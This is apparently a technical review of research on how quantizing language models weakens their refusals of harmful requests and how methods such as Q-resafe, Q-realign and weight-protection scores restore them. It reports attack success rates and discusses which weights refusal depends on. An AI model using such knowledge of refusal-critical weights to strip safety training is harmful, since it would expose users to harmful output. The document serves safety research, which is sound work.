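Rounding the unprotected weights might also have made the model more likely to refuse. Al Hakim and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal remains possible. Any over-refusal in English can't be extreme, because the protected Llama did well on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the original Llama and 72.1% for plain AWQ. They did not run a similar test in Korean or Arabic, where the gains were largest.

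### How many weights, and which ones?

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits is also very different from ordinary quantization methods, which protect around 1%. With the other 40% at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the memory needed to record which weights are protected. LLM.int8() and FP8 use only about 8 bits per weight, and models quantized with them stayed close to their original safety rates in the same study.

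Al Hakim and colleagues also tried keeping 40% and 20% of Llama's weights, and compared their score with SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful English requests. For HEx-PHI, they generated answers under 49 sampling settings and judged the worst answer to each request. The SafetyBench column gives accuracy with their score only.

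| Kept at 16 bits | Average bits | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, SNIP | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original) | 16 | 6.1% | 9.7% | – | – | 76.5% |
| None (AWQ) | 4 | 6.0% | 9.0% | – | – | 75.9% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 75.7% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.1% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 76.1% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 73.8% |

AWQ had not made Llama less safe on these two tests, so protection had no lost safety to restore. AWQ did reduce Llama's safety on the MultiJail tests, but Al Hakim and colleagues report those only with 60% protected. It is therefore unknown whether protecting a smaller set would restore refusal.

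SNIP gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at every size, and higher attack success on HEx-PHI. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their own score performs better, which the fairness tests support, but the safety results are split. The HEx-PHI differences are also small. Out of 300 requests, the gap is three at 60% and eight at 20%, where it is largest. If two quite different scores work about equally well, the exact choice of weights may not matter much when so many are protected.

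With 20% of the weights protected, SafetyBench accuracy fell to 73.8%, two points lower than with plain AWQ, even though the protected weights had no rounding error. The benchmark has more than 11,000 questions, so a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Restoring some weights to their exact values should normally help, so the protected version may differ from standard AWQ in some other way. That would also make their safety harder to compare.

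Al Hakim and colleagues did not test a random set of the same size. This matters because a random 60% of the weights would include about 60% of any safety-critical set, while a 1% set with tenfold enrichment for safety-critical weights would include only 10% of them. Protecting 60% at random might therefore preserve refusal better than protecting a small, well-chosen set.

The closest thing to a control used an inverted fairness score to protect the 60% of Gemma's weights that matter more for general text than for fairness. The resulting model scored 64.9 on a stereotype test, slightly worse than the 66.0 with plain AWQ and the original model's 66.8. This is some evidence that the choice of weights matters even when 60% are protected, but it comes from one model and one benchmark, which measures stereotypes, not refusal.

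### Q-resafe and the weights it retrains

*Q-resafe* changes weights after quantization instead of only protecting them. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one. They label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as worse, so they need no human ratings. Then they compute SNIP scores and select the top 60% of weights as safety-critical. They train the quantized model with DPO, changing only the selected weights through a LoRA update rounded to the model's low-precision format. They repeat the selection every 1,000 steps because the scores change as the model does.

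The repair works well. With ordinary conversations as the sample text, 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat complied with only 1.8% of harmful requests after Q-resafe, a far lower rate than with the three other methods that involve training. Gemma-7B complied with 10.1%, compared with 9.2% originally. When the sample text was ten harmful examples, Llama's rate rose to 13.5%, still far below the other methods' rates.

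Chen and colleagues then varied the share of Llama's weights that they updated:

| Weights updated | Attack success | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Updating the top 20% of weights achieved 70% of the largest reduction in attack success, and updating 40% achieved 90%. So the first weights in the ranking contributed more than the later ones, but nearly complete recovery required updating 60% of the model. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that training 1% of Llama-3-8B's weights worked almost as well as training all of them, but they used a different score and an unquantized model, where even a tiny update can have an effect. Unlike Qi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues didn't compare SNIP's choices with randomly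 chosen weights, so their ablation can't show whether SNIP found especially important weights or whether any 20% would have worked as well.

It is also unclear how specific the selected weights are to safety. In this ablation, the sample text was ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues say they used a cleaned version of Alpaca to identify safety-critical weights, and describe it as a mix of harmful and harmless examples. Wei and colleagues instead used Alpaca to measure how important a weight is for general ability. Q-resafe also doesn't exclude weights with high general scores, so many of its "safety-critical" weights are probably important for general ability too.

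Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also rise with every increase in the share of weights updated, reaching 7.3, compared with 6.65 for the original model. The training evidently improves the model in general as well as restoring its refusals.

The stated shares of weights may not be exact either. A LoRA update is the product of two smaller matrices. One equation in the paper restricts the product to the selected weights, but the algorithm restricts the two smaller matrices. Changing one entry in either smaller matrix affects a whole row or column of the full matrix. Under the algorithm as written, an update aimed at 20% of the weights could therefore change many others.

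A further comparison suggests that selecting weights isn't what restores refusal. For a model quantized with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA addition on top of 4-bit weights, ordinary DPO on all the weights reduced attack success to 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe. For a model quantized with LLM-QAT, DPO reduced it to 1.5% and Q-resafe to 1.6%. Selecting weights mainly saved computation, reducing the time from 3.8 GPU hours to 1.2 for QLoRA and from 9.6 to 1.2 for LLM-QAT.

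Q-resafe also repairs models quantized with some outlier protection. It reduced attack success under LLM.int8() from 19.2% to 5.2%. The 19.2% is surprising because the models Al Hakim and colleagues tested lost little safety under the same method. If that figure is right, keeping outlier channels at 16 bits was not enough to preserve refusal.

### Protection without retraining

One variant of Q-resafe comes closer to a test of protection. Chen and colleagues selected weights by SNIP score in the original model, kept them at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4, with no DPO. They don't give the share for this test, but their default is 60%. Averaged over six sampling settings, attack success was as follows:

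| Model | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | Selected weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

This looks more like preservation than the Korean and Arabic results do, because there was a loss and protection returned both models almost exactly to their starting points.

AWQ's poor result at 8 bits in the same test already suggested that something other than rounding had raised its rates, and the protected model strengthens that suspicion. A 4-bit step is about 18 times as wide as an 8-bit one, so even with 60% of its weights untouched, the protected model should have about 130 times as much total squared error as the 8-bit AWQ model, yet it was much safer. Unless the selected weights are extraordinarily sensitive, the improvement may not come from protecting them. Protecting a random 60% of the weights instead would have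 helped to settle this.

### A loss that pushes away from the pretrained model

Other methods restore safety without selecting any weights. Wee and colleagues keep the standard grid and instead learn how to rotate and rescale the values before rounding them to 4 bits. Such transformations cancel out exactly in the unrounded model, so they change its output only through the rounding errors. What is new is the loss that guides them:

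loss = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_pretrained ‖ p_quantized)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions towards those of the safety-trained model, and the second pushes them away from those of the pretrained model. To keep the training stable, the first term covers only the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the safety-trained model. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two unrounded models. The main tests used an α of 0.75.

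The new loss raised Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score to 60.1, from 57.5 with OSTQuant, which uses the same kind of transformations. The gain reversed about half of the drop caused by quantization, and average accuracy on general tasks stayed about the same. Wee and colleagues also tried three losses without the second term in the same framework, and the resulting scores were between 57.2 and 58.0. Because only the loss changed, this comparison is better controlled than those in the weight-selection studies.

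The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Wee and colleagues chose an α of 0.75 for doing best on this trade-off, and other values scored between 58.1 and 59.0. In Qwen2-7B, the new loss scored only 0.3 points higher than OSTQuant. They measured attack success only in that model, where the new loss also compared well with the alternatives. Most of their evidence is therefore about safety knowledge rather than refusal.

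The loss can also push the quantized model past the safety-trained one. Suppose safety training lowered a token's probability from 10% to 2%. The second term rewards the quantized model for going below 2%, and the reward grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With α at 1 and every token included, the loss therefore has no lowest value, although Wee and colleagues argue that it is lowest when the quantized model matches the safety-trained one. This probably explains why perplexity rose above 69,000 in that setting but stayed at 8.43 when they restricted the tokens.

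The method calibrates on 128 samples from Wikipedia articles, and its loss simply penalizes a return to pretrained behaviour. Neither refers to harmful requests, yet the method still helps. This fits the small-update hypothesis, which holds that quantization weakens refusal by erasing part of what safety training changed. The hypothesis doesn't require those changes to be in any particular set of weights.

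### Using quantization to restore refusal

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) go further and use quantization to restore refusals that chat models lost when fine-tuned on data containing harmful examples. They train a linear classifier at each layer of the original chat model to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. All of these classifiers were more than 90% accurate.

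The classifiers then guide the quantization of the fine-tuned model. For harmless requests, the usual objective applies, and each layer's output should stay close to what it was. For harmful ones, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the quantized activation and w and b define the classifier's boundary. The loss is large when the activation is on the harmless side and approaches zero as it moves deep into the harmful side. The method adjusts only two things to achieve this: how much to rescale each channel, and where to clip the largest weights.

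With 8-bit weights and activations, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. Harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which is a risk when the training objective pushes activations towards the harmful side.

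With 4-bit weights and activations, the share of harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing, and the answers became less coherent. The researchers treat the low share of harmful answers as meaningless because the model was damaged. The same happened when they calibrated only on harmful requests.

The clipping alters outlier weights. Rescaling a channel affects the output only through rounding, and rounding errors at 8 bits are small. Much of the change in behaviour may therefore come from shrinking the largest weights, although Tan and colleagues did not test clipping and rescaling separately. If so, refusal improved while the weights that other methods protect became less accurate. However, these models had already lost their refusals, so the result doesn't show what clipping would do to a model that still refuses.

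### What this implies about localization

DPO on all the weights, the contrastive loss and Q-realign each recovered at least some of the lost safety without a list of safety-critical weights. Refusal may still depend mainly on a few weights, because a loss computed on the model's output or activations can act mostly on those weights even if no one has identified them. None of these studies reports where the largest changes occurred.

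Restoring refusal by protecting a chosen set of weights is poor evidence that refusal was located in that set. Refusal also recovers when training changes every weight, or when learned transformations alter the rounding throughout the model, so there seem to be many ways to restore it.

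## Whether sensitivity scores can flag the weights that safety needs

Even if refusal has no single location, anyone who quantizes a model has to decide how to divide a limited number of bits among its parts. Mixed-precision methods already do this by scoring each part. If one of those scores tracked safety, developers could use it to protect refusal with little extra work.

### From a score to a bit budget

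A bit-allocation method divides the model into parts and estimates how much the loss would rise if each part were stored at 2 bits per weight, 3 bits, and so on. It then looks for the combination of bit widths with the smallest total rise that fits the memory budget. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (Yoshida and Ichikawa, 2026) treats this as a knapsack problem in which you pick exactly one bit width for each part.

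The table gives invented figures for a model with three parts of equal size. Each figure is the estimated rise in loss.

| Part | Web text, 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | Refusals, 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

With an average of 3 bits per weight, the best plan for web text gives A 4 bits, B 3 and C 2. This raises the loss on web text by 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.13, compared with 0.15 when every part gets 3 bits. But it raises the loss on refusals by 0.62, compared with 0.18 for equal bits. The best plan for refusals is the reverse, with 2 bits for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Mixing a few refusals into the web text wouldn't help, because the best plan stays the same until refusals make up about 4% of the text.

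Yoshida and Ichikawa also solve an idealized version in which bit widths can be fractional and each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. The best plan then gives part i

½ log₂(sensitivity of i per weight / sensitivity of j per weight)

more bits than part j. A part has to be four times as sensitive to earn one more bit, so if a score understates its importance to refusal by a factor of 16, it gets two bits too few.

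Real models have far more than three parts. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divides each matrix into small blocks. With 64-by-64 blocks, a 9-billion-weight model has about 2.2 million of them. Adding one bit at a time and measuring the loss after every change would take around ten billion hours for Llama-3-8B. ScaleBITS instead starts with the same number of bits everywhere and uses gradients to estimate how much each block would gain from one more bit or lose from one fewer. It adds a bit to the most sensitive blocks, removes one from the least sensitive, and undoes the whole step if the loss on a sample of text goes up. This takes 16 to 36 rounds, or up to an hour on one processor.

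ScaleBITS improves accuracy substantially at very low precision. With 2.1 bits per weight, simple rounding left Llama-3-8B at 24.1% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. ScaleBITS reached 39.4% with the same kind of rounding and the same memory, though the original model scored 65.3%. Its sample text was 128 passages from RedPajama, a general corpus, so nothing in the procedure would prevent it from taking bits away from a block that matters only for refusals.

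### When perplexity picks the wrong layers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this problem for mathematics in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and measured how much this worsened perplexity and the loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then ranked the layers by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.08 in Llama-3-8B and 0.02 in Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the eight layers in Llama that mattered most for perplexity were also among the top eight for mathematics, exactly the number expected by chance.

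Each model has only about 30 layers, so a weak relationship could still exist. The rankings for mathematics and for science questions were also only weakly related (0.20 and 0.08). Either each skill has its own sensitive layers, or the measurements are noisy.

Wang and colleagues then compressed Llama to an average of 3.5 bits in several ways. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and perplexity on WikiText2. The "mixed" text was half WikiText and half math problems.

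| How bits were allocated | Calibration text | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By perplexity | WikiText | 23.1 | 9.14 |
| At random | WikiText | 30.6 | 8.97 |
| Same average for every layer | WikiText | 23.3 | 9.18 |
| Same average for every layer | mixed | 39.5 | 9.29 |
| By perplexity and mathematics | WikiText | 33.7 | 8.59 |
| By perplexity and mathematics | mixed | 46.2 | 8.72 |

They present the gap between 23.1 and 46.2 as the effect of allocation, but the calibration text differs too. With WikiText in both cases, the gap is 10.6 points. The perplexity-based plan also did no better than random allocation on perplexity, so it may have been a poor plan. The effect of the calibration text is clearer, since adding mathematics problems raised accuracy by 16.2 points without any change in how the layers shared the bits.

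Calibrating only on mathematics gave slightly lower average scores across seven tests than the best mixture did, by 0.6 points in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues argue that varied text keeps the estimates from fitting one narrow task. On mathematics itself, though, Qwen did best when calibrated without WikiText.

Refusal could suffer in the same way. That would fit Kadadekar's finding that some models refused less often while their quality stayed stable, although the change of software makes this weak evidence. Nobody has repeated the layer-by-layer mathematics experiment with refusals and reported how the two rankings correlate.

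### Scoring on refusals, and why firm ones hardly count

The obvious repair is to compute the score from a safety loss, as Al Hakim and colleagues did for Critical Weight Protection. A natural choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. To see how this behaves, treat the response as a single choice between refusing and complying. The margin m is the difference between the two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient is then

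∂L/∂W_ij = (p − 1) × ∂m/∂W_ij

The second factor is how strongly the weight affects the decision. The first factor shrinks as the refusal becomes more certain. Its square falls from 0.09 at p = 0.7 to 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so the same weight gets a Fisher score 900 times lower when the model refuses firmly.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that learn one task after another, where Fisher scores determine which weights to hold in place. The scores fall to nearly zero when the network classifies an example correctly and confidently.

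Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 calibration prompts with probability 0.99 and the last one with probability 0.7. If a weight affects all 100 margins equally, the last prompt accounts for 90% of its sensitivity score. A weight that matters only for the other 99 refusals would look almost irrelevant.

It is partly reasonable for a firm refusal to get a lower score, because it can absorb more error. The margin is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 0.85 at p = 0.7. But the squared gradient exaggerates the difference. The true curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is only 21 times lower at 0.99 than at 0.7.

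Saturation is fairly easy to avoid. You can score the margin itself, which removes the factor p − 1, or use the opening of a compliant answer as the target, which keeps the factor's magnitude close to 1 when the model refuses firmly. For any single decision, saturation scales the gradients of all weights equally, so it distorts a ranking only when a score combines several decisions or, like Critical Weight Protection, subtracts a score for general ability.

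### Do local estimates fail at the size of a rounding step?

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the change from rounding may be larger. In the example above, suppose that rounding lowers the margin of a firm refusal by 5. The probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.40, and the loss rises by 0.91, whereas the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.05.

In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a larger error in a real model, using ordinary text. Rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits raised its loss by 0.100, but the gradient term predicted a rise of 0.0009, and the Fisher-based curvature term was only 0.00006 in size. Rounding one layer at a time raised the loss for all 16 layers, but the two terms together predicted a decrease for 8 of them.

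They conclude that rounding moves the weights too far for any second-order approximation to hold, but their figures suggest a different explanation. They also moved the weights part of the way towards their rounded values, and the rise in loss closely followed the quadratic 0.00089λ + 0.0915λ², where λ is the share of the distance covered.

| λ | Actual rise | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000018 | 0.000018 |
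| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.000273 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.092 |

A quadratic fitted to small steps therefore predicts 92% of the damage from full rounding, but the Fisher estimate of the curvature is about 1,500 times too small. One possible cause is averaging the loss over a long text before squaring its gradient, which lets the gradients of different tokens cancel.

If the estimate were too small by the same factor for every layer, it would still rank the layers correctly. In this model the ranking was partly right. The four layers where rounding did the most damage were all among the five with the largest Fisher estimates, but the rank correlation over all 16 layers was only about 0.24.

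Hu and colleagues also warn that layers depend on one another, so the sum of their separate scores may not match the combined effect. At 4 bits the difference was minor, since the damage from rounding each layer alone sums to 0.093, close to the 0.100 from rounding them together. It seems to be worse at lower precision. Yoshida and Ichikawa refine their plan by moving bits between matrices and checking the loss of the whole model, which helped most below 3 bits per weight. In the ScaleBITS experiments, gradients from the original model failed to rank layers by how much restoring their precision would help. Gradients from an already quantized model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the benefit.

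As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose averaging the gradient over many points on the path from the original weights to the rounded ones. With 32 points, the predicted rise was 0.1026 and the actual rise on that text was 0.1024. However, this method requires a draft of the quantized model first. For a safety loss, averaging would also reduce saturation, because some of the points lie where refusal has already weakened. In the example with the margin of 4.6, the average slope along the path is 0.18, compared with 0.01 at the start.

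This corrected score was highest, per weight, in the attention value matrices, where Qi and colleagues found many safety-critical weights. Using a better score for ordinary text might therefore protect more of the weights that refusal depends on, although the two findings come from different models.

Better estimates of general damage can also improve ordinary quality. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) compared a score called task-aligned damage with HAWQ-V2, an older Hessian-based rule, in models quantized with AWQ. When a quarter of the layers got 8 bits and the rest got 4, the newer score gave lower perplexity in every model. But the comparison measured only perplexity, so the improvement may not carry over to refusal.

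### Help, harm and the wording of a refusal

The Fisher score squares the gradient, which removes its sign. Suppose rounding raises two weights by 0.03 each, and the gradient of the refusal margin is +2 for one and −2 for the other. The first change makes refusal more likely and the second makes it less likely, but both weights get the same Fisher score. SNIP and ESI have the same limitation because they use absolute values.

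Once you know how each weight will be rounded, you can estimate the sign of its effect by multiplying the gradient by the rounding error. Hu and colleagues deliberately discard the sign because positive and negative effects cancel on the calibration text, and they worry that a method relying on this cancellation would overfit. Discarding it also makes sense if the aim is to keep the model's behavior unchanged, since changes towards refusal can cause over-refusal. It is a problem only if you want to know which weights support refusal.

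A harder problem is that the weights a score selects depend on the harmful requests used to compute it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests this with ten sets of harmful requests. For each method, the researchers divided the number of weights selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one. They repeated this after removing weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions.

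| Method | Shared by all ten | After removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 28–46% | 15–26% |
| Wanda | 55–72% | 25–37% |
| Safety neurons | 48–62% | 14–19% |

They describe this as low to moderate overlap and doubt that a stable safety region exists. But requiring all ten sets to agree is a strict test, and ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share essentially none. Even the lowest SNIP figure means that at least 28% of the weights in any one selection appear in all ten. There seems to be a common core, though many of the selected weights differ between selections. Wanda's agreement is higher partly because its scores use weight sizes, which don't depend on the text.

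The weights these scores select depend partly on the subject of the requests. When each set of requests covered only one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for more similar subjects, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. A score computed on one narrow set might therefore miss weights that matter for another kind of harm. The researchers did not test whether removing the weights that differ between subjects affects different kinds of refusal, so it is unclear how much these differences matter.

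The ten sets were mostly English, as was the AdvBench sample that Al Hakim and colleagues used, so they provide little evidence about which weights matter for refusals in other languages.

How well a score works also depends on which part of the answer it covers. Xu and colleagues found that when rounding the cache changed Qwen2.5-7B's response, the change always began at the first token, while in Mistral-7B it began anywhere from the first token to the 31st. A score based on the opening words would therefore suit Qwen better than Mistral. Any score tied to refusal phrases will miss the safe, general answers that newer models may give instead of refusing.

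### Scoring weights, layers or behaviour

You can avoid most of these problems by measuring behaviour instead of estimating it, as Xu and colleagues did when they counted lost refusals layer by layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 224 large matrices, so testing each layer or matrix is feasible, but testing 8 billion weights separately would take too much computation.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored whole layers by how much the loss on safety data rose when they added noise to one layer or quantized it. These scores did not consistently agree with SNIP or Wanda scores. The researchers then used each kind of score to choose which layers to train for greater robustness. Layers chosen by measured sensitivity gave the lowest or nearly the lowest attack success rates under quantization and noise.

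That is evidence for measuring rather than estimating, but it is weaker than it looks. The table gives attack success rates for quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench after an initial round of safety training.

| Extra training | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Selected layers | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| All layers | 6.7% | 14.0% |

When only the weights were rounded, training every layer worked better than training just the selected ones. The differences were small, and the experiment tested which layers to train, not which to protect from rounding.

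Layer scores are more stable. When Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time, the same layer caused the largest loss of refusals on different sets of prompts in every model with a clear peak. It was layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 3 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 31 in Yi-1.5-9B, so a rule such as "protect the early layers" wouldn't work for all of them. In Mixtral, 19 of the 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10% of refusals, so there is no obvious layer to protect.

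The disadvantage is that layers are large. Keeping one of 32 layers at 16 bits and the others at 4 raises the average to 4.375 bits per weight, and most of the extra memory probably goes to weights that didn't need the higher precision.

A compromise is to use gradients to make a shortlist and then test the shortlisted parts directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose something similar for finding which internal components cause a behaviour. Gradient estimates can identify the wrong components there too, so their method flags the unreliable estimates and uses extra computation only on those. For quantization, a developer could score blocks on a mix of ordinary text and varied harmful requests, then check the lowest-scoring blocks for lost refusals before reducing their precision.

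### An experiment that would settle the question

Three studies from 2026 each did part of what a decisive test requires. Xu and colleagues compared outlier channels with random ones, but only in the cache. Qi and colleagues included a random control but didn't test the weights that a quantizer protects. Al Hakim and colleagues protected weights but had no random control. None measured the overlap between protected and safety-critical weights.

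The test should start with models that refuse fewer harmful requests at 4 bits but keep most of their ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a candidate. When Liu and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits, attack success on HarmBench rose from 10.7% to 21.0%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell from 67.8% to 65.3%. The original and quantized versions must run in the same software with the same prompt format.

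Researchers would then extract the weights that several quantizers protect, such as those that SpQR and SqueezeLLM keep in 16-bit and the columns that LLM.int8() treats as outliers. For AWQ, they would have to choose a cut-off for which weights count as protected. Super weights need a separate test because damaging them ruins the model's output in general, not just its refusals.

The safety set must come from different data than the protected set and, as far as possible, from a different kind of score. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common method, the set difference with Wanda scores. That method is unsuitable here on its own, because Wanda scores resemble quantizers' scores, which inflates the overlap between the two sets, and the subtraction then reduces it. It would be better to disturb many random groups of weights, record the lost refusals and infer which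 weights refusal depends on. Repeating this with a second set of harmful requests would show how closely two safety sets agree, and a protected set is unlikely to match either one more closely than that.

A study should calculate enrichment and coverage separately for each matrix, before and after removing weights that matter for general ability. Repeating the calculation for mathematics and translation would show whether any overlap is specific to safety.

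The overlap is only a correlation, so the next step is to intervene on the weights. For each protected set and each safety set, researchers would build three control sets of the same size from the same matrices: random weights, weights of similar magnitude, and weights with similar scores on ordinary text. They would add errors the size of rounding errors to each set and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Then they would do the reverse, keeping each set at 16 bits and rounding everything else. They would need to run this second test both with the rounding grid held fixed and with the grid refitted after the protected weights are removed, to separate out the benefit of a finer grid.

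Each version of the model needs tests of refusal, over-refusal and general ability, with prompts in several languages and a separate label for gibberish responses. With 500 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 90%, two versions have to differ by about 4 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Comparing their responses to each prompt can make smaller differences detectable.

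| Result | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| Disturbing the protected set costs more refusals than disturbing any control set, for a similar loss of general ability | Refusal depends specifically on outliers |
| The protected set is equally enriched for safety, mathematics and translation, and disturbing it harms all three | Refusal depends on outliers only as other abilities do |
| Enrichment is near 1, and protecting the safety set saves refusals that protecting the outliers doesn't | Refusal depends on weights that quantizers round |
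| Protecting outliers helps only when the grid is refitted | Outliers hurt refusal by coarsening the grid for other weights |
| No small set does better than a random one | Refusal is spread too widely for selection to help |

The answer could differ between models, perhaps partly because developers train refusal in different ways. In models trained with the method from *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removing the safety neurons damaged ordinary accuracy much more than in models trained without it, so training can change how separate the weights behind refusal are from the rest. Measuring the overlap between safety weights and the weights quantization protects would take little computation, because SpQR and SqueezeLLM already store the positions of the weights they protect, and Wei and colleagues needed only 128 prompts to score a whole model for safety.
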